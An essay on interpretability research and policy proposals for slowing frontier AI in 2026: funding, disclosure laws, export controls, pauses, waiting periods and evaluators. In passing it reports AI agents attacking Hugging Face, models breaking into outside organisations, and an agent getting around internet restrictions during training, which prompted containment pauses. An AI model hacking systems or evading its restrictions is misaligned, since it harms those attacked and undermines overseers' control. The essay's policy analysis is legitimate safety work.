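DeepMind's team says that scientific disappointment was one reason for its change. Disappointment may also have been a reason for Anthropic's, but this is more of an inference. Lindsey's points about monitoring and incidents would justify practical work even if the older programme were succeeding. But if the team had been close to understanding whole models, it could have met many of those needs by completing that work. Its mixed results with circuit tracing suggest that it was not close.

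Shorter AGI timelines probably mattered too. Nanda and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within two to five years, so they particularly value research that pays off by then. But they say they would still want quick feedback if AGI were 20 years away, so they don't regard short timelines as essential to their case.

Anthropic's range of 6 to 18 months is much shorter. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that AI can finish would grow about 32-fold in 18 months, so research that takes five years would produce its results when AI is far more capable. The shorter range fits Anthropic's expectation that AI may automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but this doesn't prove that the expectation caused the change.

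Pressure to help with the next release is the hardest explanation to test. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and say they have a lot of freedom in their research. Several researchers outside the AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had argued for a broadly similar approach, which supports the denial. But both teams have worked directly on their companies' products. DeepMind's team looked for strange behaviour in Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts, and some of its findings went into the model's safety report. Lindsey's team helped to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

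Pressure can also affect a team that feels entirely free, without any order from a manager. A company can hire people who like practical work, and researchers may gradually move towards projects that impress their colleagues. At Anthropic, explaining an incident serves both safety and the company's interests, since it helps prevent the next one and reassures customers and regulators.

The evidence therefore best supports disappointment as the explanation for DeepMind's shift, and the new problems created by more capable models as the explanation for Anthropic's. The number of researchers each team keeps on work that can't help with the next few releases would be better evidence of commercial pressure than its members' stated motives.

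## Measures meant to give interpretability more time or resources

An interpretability project that can't help with the next few releases needs funding and enough time to finish. Governments could provide the money, or require companies to publish more about their safety work. Governments could also slow down capability research, which some of the companies began to ask for in 2026.

### Public money and access for outsiders

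Public funding addresses the externality problem, because a government that pays for a method loses nothing when every developer uses it.

The US government accepted part of this argument in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, start a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and that the next national plan for AI research prioritise interpretability. It set no budget for these recommendations.

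Some public programmes do have budgets. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that lets researchers experiment remotely on the activations of large open-weight models without needing their own chips. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with interpretability among the eligible subjects. Both sums are small next to what companies spend on computing, but much interpretability research doesn't need a frontier model. In his April 2025 essay, Amodei particularly encouraged neuroscientists to take up interpretability, because they can collect data from artificial networks much more easily than from brains.

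A grant can't buy access to a closed model, and it does little to change how companies use their own researchers and chips.

### What disclosure laws ask for

In the same essay, Amodei argued that governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and the public could see which companies were more responsible. This would give companies an incentive to do research their customers never see. But he opposed requiring an "AI MRI" because the method was so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

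The main rules adopted since then don't require interpretability either. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new frontier models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company can do all this without examining a model's internal activations. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought as an example of an emerging safeguard, but it doesn't require anyone to study the model's internals.

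Companies can also comply with a disclosure rule without revealing much. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company may write one document for the law and another "for real". He still values the risk reports that companies publish, which sometimes embarrass them, but doubts that a law could stop a less willing company from gaming such reports.

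By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block models that failed.

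These categories specify what testers should look for but not how, which is probably sensible while interpretability methods are unreliable. If a law only required every system card to include interpretability evidence, Anthropic would already comply, and another company could do so with a page of labelled features. Requiring strong evidence that a model has no hidden objective would give companies a much better reason to invest in interpretability. But no one can supply such evidence yet, so a strict requirement would effectively ban new models.

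### Spending a lead over China

In 2025, Amodei also proposed using export controls to gain time. If the US and its allies were clearly ahead of China as very powerful AI approached, they could use part of their lead to make interpretability more reliable before going further. He thought well-enforced controls on chips could provide a lead of one or two years. Without them, he expected the US and China to reach powerful AI at about the same time, and competition to make any slowdown "essentially impossible". In the race model, this amounts to increasing *D*, the leader's advantage, so that the leader can take more safety precautions without falling behind.

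But several US companies share the lead over China, and they also compete with each other. By November 2026, Amodei estimated that US developers were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account of his latest essay on the partisan website Freedom Bunker. Suppose one US company is two months ahead of its nearest US rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it stops alone to study its model, the US rival catches up after two months. It can use the remaining seven months of its lead over China only if its US rivals stop too. Export controls therefore do little for interpretability without an agreement among US developers or a US law.

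A leader may also prefer to use its advantage to get further ahead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Donald Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Politicians who believe this have little reason to let companies use the lead for research into how models work.

Anthropic offers some evidence that a company may give up part of a lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a later release helps interpretability only if someone uses the time to study the model.

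The New Indian Express raises another objection, drawn from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome of their two-player race model, the leader pauses and the player behind speeds up to overtake it. In the model, this danger ends when the player behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it loses its chips. If that is right, showing Beijing convincing evidence of dangerous AI behaviour could do more to prevent this outcome than tighter export controls. Interpretability might help produce such evidence.

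### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

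Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the AI labs turned to the government. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2 instead of 3. A rule that binds both would solve the problem. If only one company promised to slow down and kept its promise, the other would still race, and the first would gain 1 instead of 2.

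The letter's signatories included Chris Olah of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Leo Gao of OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nanda and Gao disagree about what interpretability should aim for, but both wanted the option of more time. By one count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

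Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024. But he thought it made the danger sound manageable with ordinary security and oversight, and he expects both to be useless once AI systems start rapidly improving themselves.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for slower capability progress now. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He proposed using the time for interpretability,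 as well as alignment, testing and more careful operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

By his own earlier estimates, two more years may not be enough. The later of his dates for very powerful AI was 2027. Adding two years gives 2029, which is still before his earliest date for a reliable "MRI for AI". The extra time would help more if researchers could use it to build narrower tools, or if AI agents made interpretability research much faster than he had assumed.

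Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. But as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports, the companies kept launching products, including two new Claude models within a month of the essay. The launches didn't break a promise, since Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, but they don't suggest much of a slowdown.

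The US government was less receptive. The New Indian Express reports that within three days Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. At the end of September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports outside checks but is voluntary. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve US dominance and shut China out of AI governance.

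Other critics saw a plan to protect the largest companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would stifle new companies that can't afford to comply. Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses this by exempting small start-ups. Its rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

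The charge of collusion is harder to dismiss, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, and an agreement to improve models more slowly could have that effect. Amodei acknowledges the legal problem and wants the government to permit such coordination. The difference between a safety agreement and a cartel would then depend on whether officials could check how the companies used the extra time.

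### What stopped during the 2026 pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work several times in 2026, and their stated reasons are the best evidence of what companies do with extra time. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported on OpenAI's September pause.

| Start | Company | What stopped | Reason |
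|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about the new model's hacking ability |
| Summer | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments, the latter for several weeks | Its models' break-ins at outside organisations |
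| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions during training |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better protection of the model's weights, and better alignment |

The first three pauses followed incidents, and the companies were mainly concerned with containment. OpenAI said in September that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It later brought Goodfire's interpretability researchers into the company.

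Anthropic's November delay is the most relevant to interpretability, because Amodei says no incident caused it. He announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, initial training and model operations teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists their new areas as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

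None of these accounts lists interpretability among the areas receiving staff, though some of the staff may work on it under alignment or monitoring. The most specific achievements concern security. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive models to isolated computing clusters. Isolation could even slow interpretability research, since researchers need direct access to a model's activations.

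Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose many customers by releasing a model late while its smaller-scale research and everyone else's research continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

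The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay. Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date and the new one, and it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter does believe the date changed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its S-1, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

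### Two weeks to study a new model

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified government agency extend it.

Making capability researchers wait to use a new model could help interpretability more than delaying the start of training, because interpretability researchers would have the finished model to study. They could also use it to speed up their work before capability researchers had access. If a company trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would give them this advantage about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait two-thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, capability researchers would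 always be one model behind. This is one of the few proposals that would directly favour interpretability in the use of AI agents.

Two weeks is still short for some methods. Circuit tracing was estimated earlier to take about 12 hours of work for each prompt understood. At that rate, one researcher would understand six or seven prompts in two weeks (80 working hours) and about 40 in ninety days. A team that already had a probe or a natural language autoencoder to adapt could learn much more in the first two weeks.

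Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule as AI automated more of its own development, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, if the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is too short to allow this. He would therefore pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have proposed permanently banning superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

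The rule's exemption for safety research is also its weakest point. A company could train a probe to find reward hacking and then use the same probe to improve its next model. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company itself decides whether such work counts as safety research.

### Evaluators and a promised framework

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company much as some bank supervisors do, could make such promises easier to believe. If they could confirm that a rival was waiting, a careful company would have less reason to fear being the only one to wait.

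Anthropic committed in September to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. Both have since let evaluators in, but Mowshowitz writes that neither gives them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who can't see training data or activations could check whether a company followed its waiting period, but not whether it used the time to learn anything about its model.

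Checking other countries would be much harder. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the one behind the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. An agreement with China would probably need evaluators inside Chinese companies too, or some way of monitoring chips that both governments trusted.

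Anthropic has promised two policy papers. One, due on 15 December 2026, will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. The other, due on 15 January 2027, will either propose ways to control the pace of AI development or explain why the company decided not to. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company would accept evaluators even if other developers did not, but would slow down more generally only if the whole industry did.

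Amodei's November essay suggests what the second paper may contain. He would limit models' capability rather than computing power, by letting an agency stop companies from training or using models above certain levels unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he gives no figures for those levels. Lifland prefers to cap companies' computing power for AI research, and opposes letting the pace of development depend on a company's argument that its model is safe.

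Amodei's rule would give companies a strong reason to fund interpretability research, because better evidence of safety could let them release a more capable model. But an agency would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and the field has no accepted measure of how well anyone understands a model. A cap on computing power wouldn't require that judgment, but a company could comply with it without doing any interpretability research.
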